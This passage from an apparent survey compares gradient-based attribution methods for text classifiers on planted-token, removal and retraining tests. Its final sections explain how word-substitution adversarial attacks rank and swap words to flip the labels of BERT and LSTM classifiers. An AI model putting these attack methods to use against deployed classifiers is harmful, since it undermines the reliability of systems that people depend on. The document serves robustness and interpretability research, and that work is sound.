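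Seemingly minor settings also mattered. For single tokens on BERT, integrated gradients with a padding-token baseline had a precision of 0.79 on SST2, the highest of its three baselines, but 0.28 on IMDB, the lowest. Increasing the number of altered copies LIME used from 100 to 1,000 raised its precision on Toxicity from 0.67 to 0.98. But for the gradient norms on BERT, it made no difference whether the program used L1 or L2, or whether it differentiated the score or the probability.

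### Why the sign matters on BERT

The ranks suggest that gradient times input was sensitive to the planted words on BERT but often gave them the wrong sign. Bastings and colleagues sorted signed scores from most positive to most negative. On IMDB, the single planted token came first in 59% of reviews, yet its mean rank was 106. Its average rank in the other 41% must have been about 257, which is close to the bottom of a typical review. A word with a score near zero would rank near the middle. SST2 shows the same pattern, with an average rank of about 24 in the texts where the token didn't come first.

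Normalisation is a likely cause, because it removes nearly all of what gradient times input is meant to measure. The sign of what remains may carry little information about the word, but its size can still be large when the gradient is long. The gradient's norm avoids this problem because it has no sign. Averaging the gradient's 768 components with their signs kept also failed, with a precision between 0.34 and 0.46 on BERT.

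A negative score isn't always a mistake, however. When "#0" comes before "#1", the text has label 0, but strengthening "#1" might well push the model towards label 1. A signed score could then be right about the direction and still put "#1", one of the two decisive words, at the bottom of the list. Sorting by absolute value might improve the gradient times input ranking whether or not the negative score is a mistake, at least for finding words that matter in either direction.

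The norms did much better on BERT than on the LSTM, and signs don't explain the difference. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this.

### Using the norm to find faults in data

In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2023), Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, two of whom had worked on the 2021 test, applied the L2 norm to whole datasets. For each text, they kept the scores of the five top-ranked tokens, then grouped texts with similar top tokens.

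They first tried this on SST2 with planted pairs, using a BERT classifier. One group contained exactly the 227 planted texts that the model had assigned to one label. With integrated gradients, the best group contained 85% of them.

They then took 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative. In one group, the top tokens were almost all numbers, because the reviewers had written ratings such as "4/10" that reveal the label. A search found 245 reviews with such ratings. The group contained half of these reviews, and 98% of the reviews in the group had a rating. With integrated gradients, only 13% of the reviews in the best group had a rating, hardly more than the 10% in the whole sample.

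The missed half of the reviews shows that natural shortcuts are harder to find than planted ones. Most of these reviews had at most one digit among their five top-ranked tokens. The norm may have failed to rank the digits highly, or the model may have relied on other words. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody planted the ratings.

In the Toxicity data, the method revealed automatically generated comments that began with "redirect talk:", all labelled non-toxic. They made up more than 1% of the test set and are of little use for learning or measuring what makes a comment toxic. Ebert and colleagues also collected the ten words with the highest average scores in toxic comments. Inserting one of these words into a non-toxic comment raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.41 on average. Words chosen by how strongly they were associated with the toxic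 label raised it by 0.31, so the gradient helped, but simple word statistics alone achieved much of the same increase.

### Newer tests and decoder models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small 2019 decoder (a causal transformer that generates text), to classify the sentiment of IMDB reviews. They planted one actor's name only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. These shortcuts were much rarer than the artificial tokens, which were in a sixth of the 2021 training texts. Even so, with the names in 0.3% of training reviews, accuracy fell by 33 points when a name appeared in a review of the opposite sentiment. At 1%, the model got nearly all such reviews wrong.

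Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether each method gave the planted name a higher score than a random name in the same review. LIME separated planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. So did a new method that adds up the evidence selected attention heads take from each token in favor of a label. The researchers used absolute scores, so the signs of the scores can't explain why integrated gradients did worse. They didn't test the gradient norm.

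In contrast, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues found in *GECOBench* (2024) that integrated gradients did best, ahead of the plain gradient, across five BERT models with different layers trained. They rewrote 1,610 sentences in female, male and non-binary versions, so that "She touches the heart of her Aunt" also appeared as "He touches the heart of his Uncle". Only the gendered words differed, and the classifier had to identify the version.

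This contradicts the 2021 result less than it seems. Wilming and colleagues measured the share of a text's total score that falls on the gendered words, not their rank. Suppose a gendered word has a score of 5 and twenty other words score 1 each. The gendered word ranks first but gets only a fifth of the total. Gradient norms are rarely close to zero for any word, so they can do badly on this measure even when they rank the words perfectly. The answer key also comes from the data, and a pretrained model could still use other words that it associates with gender.

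Scores improved when the researchers trained BERT's embeddings as well as its final layer, although accuracy on the version with all gendered words changed was already 98.7% when they trained only the final layer. Gradient times input did best on a one-layer attention model trained from scratch, so its failure on BERT doesn't extend to every model with attention.

The most worrying results for the norm come from a grammar task. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* tests a language model on choosing between the singular and plural forms of a verb in 29,000 natural sentences. The decisive word is the verb's subject. The table shows how often the subject was among the two top-ranked tokens when the model chose correctly. For the norm, it gives the better result of L1 and squared L2. AttnLRP is one of the modified backward passes from the previous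 section.

| Model | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | AttnLRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| BERT-large | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.24 |

The BERT rows support the 2021 result on ordinary words, but on the Llama models the norm was barely better than chance. AttnLRP found the subject in almost nine sentences out of ten, so the models seemed to use it, and the problem is probably in the gradient. A gradient sink at the first token could take one of the top two places, but it can't explain the whole failure.

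Choosing a verb form is similar to choosing between two labels, but fine-tuning a Llama model as a classifier could change its gradients. The norm's advantage therefore seems fairly well supported for BERT, but assuming it for a recent decoder would be risky. None of these later tests used a newer encoder such as ModernBERT, so whether the advantage holds there is also unknown.

### Planted words are an easy case

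The artificial tokens in the 2021 test completely determined the label, and nothing else in the text could replace them. The test therefore leaves out the case that is hardest for gradients in theory, where several words each provide enough evidence for the label. A review with "flawless", "masterpiece" and ten mildly positive words has no single decisive word for a test to plant. A method that finds "#0" every time could still rank those twelve words badly.

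The planted tokens were also new to the model, which learned their embeddings from a limited set of texts. Since the norm favours short vectors, a new token could rank high partly because of its vector's length. One could check this on the ordinary texts that contained a single artificial token, where the token had no effect on the label. If the norm still ranked it first, some of the success on BERT would come from the token being unfamiliar to the model. The comparison with random names in the GPT-2 experiment controls for this better, because both names are ordinary words and only one predicts the label.

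## Tests that remove the top-ranked words

Planting words shows clearly whether a ranking is faithful, but only for classifiers trained on altered data. For any other classifier, the usual test removes the top-ranked words and measures how much the score for the predicted class falls. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall more than it does after removing the same number of random words. The reverse test keeps only the top-ranked words and checks whether the prediction holds.

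### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues gave the two tests their usual names in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Comprehensiveness is the probability of the predicted label on the full text minus its probability without the top words, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the probability of that label on the full text minus its probability with only the top words, so a low value is good. Testers usually compute both for several numbers of top words and average the results.

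Take the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", which the classifier in the first section labelled positive with a probability of 0.82. Suppose a gradient norm ranking gives the order "handsome", "unfulfilling", "suspense", "drama", "but", and that the classifier returns these (invented) probabilities:

| Top words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
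|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

The averages are 0.34 for comprehensiveness and 0.03 for sufficiency. The first sufficiency value is negative because the classifier scores "handsome" alone as more positive than the whole review.

Comprehensiveness drops from 0.47 to 0.27 in the second row because "unfulfilling" counts against the positive label, so removing it raises the probability again. The output is sensitive to this word, as the norm indicates. But a signed ranking would put "unfulfilling" last, and removing the other four words one after another might give probabilities of 0.35, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.21, for an average comprehensiveness of 0.54. The norm therefore gets a lower comprehensiveness score because it has no sign, even when it finds the words that the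 output is sensitive to.

The result also depends on whether the tester deletes, masks, zeroes or replaces the words. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) replace the words and warn against comparing scores from tests that alter the text in different ways.

Some tests count how many words must be removed to change the prediction, instead of measuring changes in probability. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) removed tokens in ranked order until the predicted label changed. With BERT on SST, they had to remove 65% of the tokens when ranking by gradient times input, 66% in random order, and 55% when ranking by attention weights. On news topics, the figures were 64%, 67% and 43%. This is an old result on one model family, but it fits later evidence that normalisation makes gradient times input unreliable on BERT.

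### Confident answers to nonsense

The main objection to all these tests is that removing words produces text unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If the classifier's score falls, the removed words may have mattered, or the classifier may behave oddly on broken text. This odd behavior can also keep the score high even when the removed words mattered.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how high a model's confidence can stay as words are removed. They scored words by gradient times input, removed the word with the lowest score, recomputed the scores and repeated this as long as the prediction stayed the same. They also ran a wider search, exploring up to five candidate removals at each step, to find the shortest possible text. The models, all older than BERT, answered questions about a passage (SQuAD),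 judged whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and answered questions about pictures (VQA).

On average, the search cut the SQuAD questions to 2.3 words, the SNLI sentences to 1.5 and the picture questions to 2.3. It cut one question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. By the usual definition, "did" has a sufficiency of −0.13, which is an excellent score even though a reader learns nothing from the word.

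Feng and colleagues then gave the shortened texts to people. Human accuracy on SQuAD (measured by word overlap with the right answer) fell from 81% to 32%, and accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 76% to 41%. When people chose between the shortened text and an equally short text of random words, they split almost evenly, so the words kept by the gradient method looked no more sensible to them than random ones.

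The fault lay in the model, which had not learned to give lower confidence on fragments, rather than in the gradient's ranking of the words. One question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage said where each of the two teams had practised. "Broncos" was the first word removed, and the model's confidence rose slightly even though the question can't be answered without it. Feng and colleagues point out that the low score for "Broncos" was correct, because the model's prediction did not depend on it.

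The procedure also makes the result look more extreme than an ordinary removal test would. The word with the lowest signed score is often the one that counts most against the prediction, so removing it tends to raise the model's confidence. Repeating this step searches for texts that keep the model confident, and can find strange ones that random removal would rarely produce. The experiment therefore shows that good sufficiency doesn't prove the model relied on the remaining words in the full text, but it doesn't measure how often a typical sufficiency score is misleading.

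As one remedy, Feng and colleagues trained the models further on shortened texts from the training data, with an objective that favored spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed, and the average shortened SQuAD question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The gains were smaller on SNLI (1.5 to 2.2 words) and on questions about pictures (2.3 to 2.9), so many of the fragments must still have been close to nonsense.

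Their examples also show that a ranking computed only once can become outdated as words are removed. In the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. These scores came from deleting words rather than from gradients, so the instability isn't specific to gradients.

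### Retraining after every removal

If text with words removed differs from the classifier's training data, one can train the classifier on such text. Hooker and colleagues did this for images in 2019 in a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the top-ranked tenth of every input in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy, then repeats this with two tenths, three tenths and so on. If accuracy falls faster than with random removal, the top-ranked parts contain information that matters for the task.

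Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text and fixed a weakness in it. In their example, "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a ranking might correctly put "great" first and "movie" second. After the tester masks both, "liked" still reveals the sentiment, so the retrained model stays accurate and the ranking looks bad. In their recursive version, the tester uses the retrained model to rank the words again after each round of masking. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" first, and the next round masks it.

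They checked this on artificial data with 16 numbers per example, only four of which carried information about the label, and those four all carried the same information. In both tests, the weights of a linear model supplied the ranking. The recursive test gave exactly the curve expected from the true order, while the original test gave a worse one.

The main experiment used eight datasets and two models, RoBERTa and a recurrent network with attention. It compared the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients with 50 steps and, for the recurrent network only, attention. No method was consistently best, and whether a method beat random masking depended on the model and the task. On a set of long medical records about diabetes, the gradient looked faithful only in the recursive test, because these records contain a lot of repetition. Integrated gradients was rarely worth the extra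 computation.

Their gradient score differs slightly from the usual gradient norm. They differentiated with respect to each token's one-hot vector, which gives one number for every vocabulary entry, and took the L2 norm of those numbers. Each number is the dot product of the embedding gradient with that entry's embedding. Directions in which many embeddings have large components therefore count for more than in the usual norm, so the two scores can rank words differently.

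Retraining answers the objection, but it takes a lot of computation. This experiment used nine masking levels and five repetitions, which makes 45 training runs for one ranking method on one dataset. More fundamentally, the retrained models aren't the target classifier. Suppose the original classifier relies entirely on the word "great" and has never learned to use "liked". A retrained model can learn to use "liked", so the results depend on the information in the dataset as well as on the classifier we wanted to explain. This is a serious drawback for an auditor who has to explain one particular model.

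### Classifiers trained to accept masks

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids both the unfamiliar text and the repeated training by fine-tuning the classifier once, on both complete texts and texts with random tokens masked. With RoBERTa, this caused no loss of performance on 16 datasets. The tester can then run the recursive test on this one model, masking more of the text and recomputing the ranking each time. A statistical check at every step shows whether the masked texts still resemble the training texts.

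The paper also argues that scores based on masking a word are valid only for a model trained in this way. That seems right in principle, though an unfamiliar mask probably distorts rankings much more in some models than in others.

Fine-tuning with masks looks like the best available option for anyone about to train a new encoder, because it adds little work and makes later tests much easier to interpret. It doesn't help with a classifier that someone else has already trained and deployed. Fine-tuning that classifier again with masks would produce a different model, as retraining does, but it would only have to be done once.

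### Equal amounts of remaining text

A further problem affects tests that use the scores themselves, not just their order. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed "soft" versions of the two measures to avoid cutting text abruptly. The sufficiency test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets it to zero. The comprehensiveness test uses the score as the probability of removal, so it zeroes the embedding of a token with a score of 0.9 nine times out of ten.

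Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favours any method whose scores are high on average, because the sufficiency test then keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, the plain gradient 21 and gradient times input 19. Random scores also got a better sufficiency result than either gradient method, 0.132 against 0.087 and 0.086 (higher is better in this version). They did better because they left more of the review intact, which makes the test hard to defend as a measure of faithfulness.

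Their correction raises all the scores of a text to the same power, chosen so that the average score matches a fixed target. For example, with scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 1.37 of four words are kept. Taking square roots changes the scores to 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which raises that average to 2.1 words and leaves the order unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 targets, from 5% to 95% of the text, and measure the area under the resulting curve.

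With the correction, the plain gradient beat random scores on sufficiency in all four combinations of dataset (SST-2 and IMDB) and model (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), but on comprehensiveness in only one. Most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text was kept or removed. So the gradient carries some information about these models, but there is little sign that it identifies a few decisive words. The test still sets embeddings to zero, which Huang and Chan acknowledge may produce inputs unlike any natural text.

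### Gradient scores in recent comparisons

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025) tested the gradient norm on both encoders and a decoder in *NormXLogit*, which makes their numbers the most useful recent ones for this method. They fine-tuned or obtained classifiers for film reviews (SST-2), for whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and for whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). The table gives comprehensiveness, averaged over removals of different sizes.

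| Dataset and model | Random order | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 0.245 | 0.331 | 0.339 | 0.367 |
| SST-2, DeBERTa | 0.266 | 0.320 | 0.345 | 0.346 |
| SST-2, Llama 2 7B | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.236 | 0.220 |
| MNLI, BERT | 0.361 | 0.460 | 0.456 | 0.466 |
| MNLI, DeBERTa | 0.445 | 0.535 | 0.565 | 0.571 |
| MNLI, Llama 2 7B | 0.421 | 0.364 | 0.442 | 0.448 |
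| QNLI, BERT | 0.273 | 0.360 | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| QNLI, DeBERTa | 0.306 | 0.365 | 0.382 | 0.381 |
| QNLI, Llama 2 7B | 0.284 | 0.334 | 0.353 | 0.336 |

On the two encoders, the norm beat a random order on every dataset, and it did so on sufficiency too. On Llama 2, it was worse than random on two of the three datasets by either measure. The grammar test in the previous section showed the same split between BERT-type and Llama models. The split is more convincing because it appears in two very different kinds of experiment.

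Gradient times input does surprisingly well on BERT here, given how badly it did with planted words. This is probably because Abbasi and colleagues used the L1 norm to combine the numbers for each token, which suggests that they multiplied the gradient and the embedding element by element and then added up the absolute values. If so, their method is in effect different from the dot product of the same name, because the products can't cancel and the score is unsigned.

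The cause of the failure on Llama 2 is less clear. The norm tends to favour tokens with short embeddings, while rarer and more informative words tend to have longer ones. On SST-2, ranking tokens by embedding length alone reached 0.299 on Llama 2 and beat all three gradient methods. But on the other two datasets it did no better than a random order, so embedding length can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also changed the removal method along with the model, masking words for BERT and DeBERTa but deleting them for Llama 2, which has no mask token.

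Even on BERT, the norm is far from the best available ranking. DecompX, a method that tracks each token's contribution forward through the layers, reached 0.574 on SST-2, 0.585 on MNLI and 0.460 on QNLI. The norm's advantage over random order was between a quarter and a half of DecompX's, depending on the dataset. Some of this gap may arise because the norm has no sign, as in the five-word example, so the gap probably overstates how many important words the norm misses.

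A method can do well on comprehensiveness and poorly on sufficiency, as NormXLogit, the method that Abbasi and colleagues propose, does on MNLI with BERT. NormXLogit multiplies the length of a token's embedding by the score that the final classification layer gives to the token's last vector. Its comprehensiveness was 0.556, well above the norm's 0.460. Its sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.381, which is worse than a random order (0.362) and much worse than the norm (0.250). Abbasi and colleagues explain that the words it selects matter through their context, which the sufficiency test removes.

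In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested a newer decoder, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without fine-tuning it as a classifier, they asked it for the sentiment of IMDB reviews and set the embeddings of selected review tokens to zero. The table gives the area under the curve for the probability of the correct answer.

| Ranking | Top tokens zeroed (lower is better) | Only top tokens kept (higher is better) | Difference |
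|---|---|---|---|
| random order | 84.44 | 85.93 | 1.49 |
| plain gradient | 84.52 | 84.58 | 0.06 |
| gradient times input | 82.65 | 84.34 | 1.69 |
| integrated gradients | 81.29 | 92.41 | 11.12 |
| last-layer attention | 79.68 | 91.57 | 11.89 |
| layer-wise target propagation | 69.34 | 99.51 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient was useless here. Layer-wise target propagation, which sends the direction of the correct answer backwards through a simplified version of the network, did far better with the same single forward and backward pass. Jantsch and colleagues suggest that IMDB is hard because the sentiment is spread over many tokens. This fits the finding that, for most rankings, removing the top-ranked words barely lowered the probability, since a long review usually has plenty of evidence left after a few words are removed.

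However, the plain gradient also did poorly on SQuAD, where the evidence is in one short span rather than spread across the text. Its difference was −3.27, compared with 1.75 for a random order and 61.61 for integrated gradients. "Plain gradient" can mean either a norm or a signed sum of the gradient's components, and signed averaging also failed on BERT in the planted-word test, so this comparison is weaker evidence against the norm than the Llama 2 results.

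The oldest large comparison of this kind on transformers, by Atanasova and colleagues in 2020, had results more favourable to gradients. They tested two ways of reducing gradients to one number per token, the mean and the L2 norm. According to Chrysostomou and Aletras, the study found that gradient methods on transformers were generally more faithful than simple surrogate models such as LIME, although explanations of transformers were less faithful than those of simpler networks. Those transformers were encoders, so the finding is compatible with the recent failures on decoders.

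### Agreement with deletion scores

A more direct test compares the gradient ranking with a ranking by deletion scores. Feng and colleagues report that their gradient score selected the same words for removal as testing every word did. This result is encouraging, but it covers only the least important words, and they used gradient times input on models older than transformers.

No widely known study seems to report the rank correlation between gradient norms and deletion scores on a transformer classifier. The closest results are in earlier sections, such as the partial overlap that Zhao and colleagues found between estimated and real effects in a small language model. The gap is odd because the experiment takes little compute. Testing a thousand short reviews of 26 tokens each needs 27,000 forward passes, which would take about two minutes at the speed the first section gives for a small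 encoder. Anyone who plans to use gradients in place of deletion could run this check on their own classifier first.

However, a high correlation would only show that the gradient is a good substitute for deletion. The two methods could agree and both be wrong about what the model relies on. Madsen and colleagues criticise earlier studies for judging attention by its correlation with gradients or deletion scores, because none of these is known to be faithful.

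A related problem is that removal tests are partly circular. When a test removes one word, comprehensiveness equals that word's deletion score, or its mask score if the test uses masks. No ranking can beat a ranking by deletion scores at this step, because that ranking puts first the word whose deletion lowers the prediction most. When the test removes several words, the deletion ranking may no longer be the best, because words can be redundant. But a program could still search directly for the set of words whose removal lowers the prediction most, and it would score very well without explaining anything beyond the test itself.

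The gradient only approximates the effect of removing a word, so when only the top-ranked word is removed, it can at best tie with a ranking made by removing each word in turn. A poor comprehensiveness score may mean that the gradient ranked the wrong words highest, or that it correctly measured sensitivity to small changes, which the test doesn't measure. Tests with planted words avoid this problem because their correct answers don't depend on removal. Removal tests still suit a defender who wants to know which word to delete from a suspicious text, but an attacker who replaces words with synonyms needs a different test.

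## Comparisons of ranking methods in word-substitution attacks

The obvious way to test a ranking method is to run the attack with it. A greedy word-substitution attack ranks the words of a text once, then works down the list until the predicted label changes or the list runs out. At each word, it tries every permitted synonym and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label.

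The ranking can affect the attack's success rate (the share of attempted texts whose label changes), its number of queries (runs of the model), and the share of words it changes. All three also depend on the available synonyms, so a fair comparison of rankings has to keep the synonyms fixed.

### The 2020 benchmark

Yoo and colleagues did this because earlier papers had often changed the synonyms and the search method together. They attacked BERT-base on 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 short film reviews (MR) and 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR. They used three sources of synonyms:

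- Embedding: near neighbours in a word-embedding space adjusted to bring synonyms together, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.
- HowNet: a knowledge base that describes words by basic units of meaning.
- WordNet: a database of English words and their synonyms.

A replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the whole altered text had to score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. The attack could change each word only once and did not change stop words.

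The comparison covers five ways of ordering words: by gradient norm, by deletion score, by the score from substituting the unknown-word token, by weighted saliency, and at random. Weighted saliency multiplies a word's unknown-token score by the largest effect that any of its synonyms has. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model, texts, synonyms | Gradient | Deletion | Unknown token | Weighted saliency | Random |
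|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp, embedding | 33.2 | 33.7 | 33.2 | 35.3 | 29.9 |
| BERT, Yelp, HowNet | 77.6 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 95.1 | 72.3 |
| BERT, Yelp, WordNet | 53.7 | 54.3 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 53.9 |
| BERT, MR, embedding | 19.8 | 17.0 | 17.8 | 21.0 | 17.6 |
| BERT, MR, HowNet | 56.6 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 73.6 | 48.8 |
| BERT, MR, WordNet | 53.4 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 58.2 | 53.4 |
| BERT, SNLI, embedding | 18.8 | 18.5 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
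| BERT, SNLI, HowNet | 68.4 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 86.9 | 82.6 |
| BERT, SNLI, WordNet | 46.9 | 46.7 | 47.3 | 49.1 | 46.2 |
| LSTM, Yelp, embedding | 49.3 | 49.1 | 49.3 | 51.2 | 47.4 |
| LSTM, Yelp, HowNet | 90.0 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 97.3 | 88.3 |
| LSTM, Yelp, WordNet | 75.3 | 75.3 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 74.6 |
| LSTM, MR, embedding | 35.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 34.4 |
| LSTM, MR, HowNet | 76.6 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 86.2 | 68.0 |
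| LSTM, MR, WordNet | 72.8 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 71.8 |

The gradient order beat the random order in 12 of the 15 rows, but by more than four points in only three, all with HowNet. It beat the deletion order in six rows, tied in one and lost in eight. It never beat deletion by more than three points, and each MR figure, based on 500 texts, has a standard error of about two points. With HowNet, it lost to deletion by 14 points on Yelp and 16 on SNLI.

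Yoo and colleagues are clearly right to conclude that an attacker without white-box access loses little by ranking words with deletion or unknown-token replacement. Roth and colleagues say that all the methods performed similarly on the benchmark. That fits the results for embedding and WordNet substitutions, but it leaves out the large gaps with HowNet.

### Why did the gradient lose to a random order?

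On SNLI with HowNet, the attack changed 68.4% of labels when it replaced words in gradient order and 82.6% when it replaced them in random order. With 1,000 texts, a gap of 14 points is much too large to be due to chance, and Yoo and colleagues don't explain it.

The gradient ranking is unlikely to be the whole problem. The attack ranks words before looking up any synonyms, so the gradient rankings should be essentially the same for all three synonym sources, and the gradient order did slightly better than random order with the two sources other than HowNet. Even with HowNet, the gradient order changed a slightly smaller share of words than the random order (5.9% against 6.2%) on the SNLI texts that every search method attacked successfully.

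The similarity limit could partly explain this result. Each replacement makes the text less similar to the original, and in a short text one poor replacement uses up much of the change the limit allows. If the words with the largest gradients had HowNet replacements that altered the text a lot but the prediction only a little, the attack would reach the limit before it got to better words. However, the random order did nearly as well as deletion here, which suggests that the attack seldom reached the limit. A fault in this one run is also possible.

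The SNLI result is therefore weak evidence against gradient rankings until someone repeats it. The Yelp result is stronger evidence, because with HowNet the gradient order did worse than the deletion order on the LSTM too.

### Queries and words changed

The gradient's main advantage is speed. The next table gives the average number of queries per successful attack on BERT and the average share of words changed.

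| Texts, synonyms | Queries, gradient | Queries, deletion | Queries, random | Words changed, gradient | Words changed, deletion | Words changed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, embedding | 55 | 189 | 61 | 6.2% | 6.9% | 8.2% |
| Yelp, HowNet | 189 | 364 | 279 | 5.6% | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| Yelp, WordNet | 94 | 238 | 118 | 9.1% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| MR, embedding | 14 | 29 | 12 | 8.6% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
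| MR, HowNet | 46 | 59 | 49 | 8.3% | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| MR, WordNet | 24 | 40 | 24 | 14.6% | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| SNLI, embedding | 5 | 22 | 5 | 6.6% | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| SNLI, HowNet | 25 | 47 | 30 | 5.9% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| SNLI, WordNet | 10 | 30 | 11 | 8.1% | 8.2% | 8.7% |

Deletion uses one query per word to rank the words before the attack tries any synonyms. On Yelp, the gradient order needed 134 to 175 fewer queries than deletion. With a very small query budget, the gradient and random orders succeed more often than deletion because they start replacing words while deletion is still ranking them. At larger budgets, deletion succeeds more often than the random order.

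The average query counts make the gradient ranking look somewhat more efficient than it is. Each average covers only the texts successfully attacked with that ranking, so a ranking that fails on difficult texts appears to need fewer queries. On Yelp with HowNet, the gradient ranking averages 189 queries over the 77.6% of texts attacked successfully, and deletion averages 364 over 91.9%.

The share of words changed is easier to compare because it is measured only on texts that every search method attacked successfully. On these texts, the gradient order changed fewer words than the random order in all nine rows. On Yelp with HowNet, it achieved about 80% of deletion's improvement over random in words changed, but only 27% of deletion's improvement in success rate. The gradient seems to rank words almost as well as deletion in texts that are easy to attack, but less well in others.

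### Influence and replaceability

A word can strongly influence the label and still be useless to an attacker. Suppose a classifier labels a review containing the phrase "a gripping Hitchcock film" as positive. Replacing "Hitchcock" with the unknown-word token lowers the probability of that label by 0.30, compared with 0.25 for "gripping" and 0.08 for "film". But "Hitchcock" has no synonym, and the best synonym for "gripping", "riveting", lowers the probability by only 0.02. Replacing "film" with "flick" lowers it by 0.12.

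An attack that ranks by influence starts with "Hitchcock", which it can't change, and then wastes a replacement on "gripping". Weighted saliency multiplies the two numbers for each word, which gives 0 for "Hitchcock", 0.005 for "gripping" and 0.0096 for "film", so it starts with "film".

Weighted saliency had the highest success rate of the five orders in every row of the benchmark. On MR with HowNet, it beat the gradient by 17 percentage points and deletion by 20. But it has to test every synonym of every word first, which took 205 queries, compared with 46 for the gradient. A greedy search with no fixed ranking, which retests every possible replacement before each change, used 214 queries and succeeded on 78.6% of the same texts, compared with 73.6% for weighted saliency. Yoo and colleagues therefore doubt that weighted saliency is worth using.

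The limited supply of synonyms also explains why all five orders nearly tie when the synonyms come from the embedding source. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) counted the neighbours of each word in that embedding space in *Don't Search for a Search Method*. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, the average word has 0.72 neighbours. Words with at least one neighbour have 2.63 on average, so only about 27% of the vocabulary has any replacement, even before the checks on part of speech and whole-text similarity. If a short review has twelve words that aren't stop words, perhaps three of them can change, and every order soon reaches all three.

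Berger and colleagues also removed all the similarity limits, which raised success on MR to 99.8% with the deletion order and 99.6% with a random one. They did not test the gradient order. The deletion order still required changing fewer words, 16.4% compared with 20.2% for the random order. Success rates can therefore fail to reveal a difference between rankings when either almost no words or almost all words can be replaced.

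The order in which an attack tries words should matter more when it can change only a limited number of them. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, replaced the attack's deletion ranking with random selection while changing the same share of words. BERT's accuracy under attack rose by more than 45% on each of three datasets. In the 2020 benchmark, by contrast, an attack using a random order could make up for poor early choices by continuing through the text.

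In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) went further and tried attacking words in the worst possible order. Their attack ranks words by mask score, keeps only a set percentage from the top of the list, and takes replacements from BERT's own predictions. They used it on a BERT model for MNLI sentence pairs with 85.1% accuracy before the attack.

| Order | Accuracy under attack | Words changed |
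|---|---|---|
| most important first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| least important first | 27.2% | 15.0% |

The ranking clearly helps, but attacks that started with the least important words still made the classifier mislabel about two-thirds of the texts it had labelled correctly. When replacements are this loosely constrained, an attacker has little need to know which words matter. *LimeAttack* (2023), which ranks words with LIME, reports a smaller effect from ranking. Selecting words at random instead lowered its success rate against BERT by 9% on MR and 6% on SST-2, under a limit of 1,000 queries.

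Word salience also only weakly predicts success when people write adversarial texts by hand. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), the average salience of the words people replaced had a correlation of 0.26 with success, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation in whether an attack worked.

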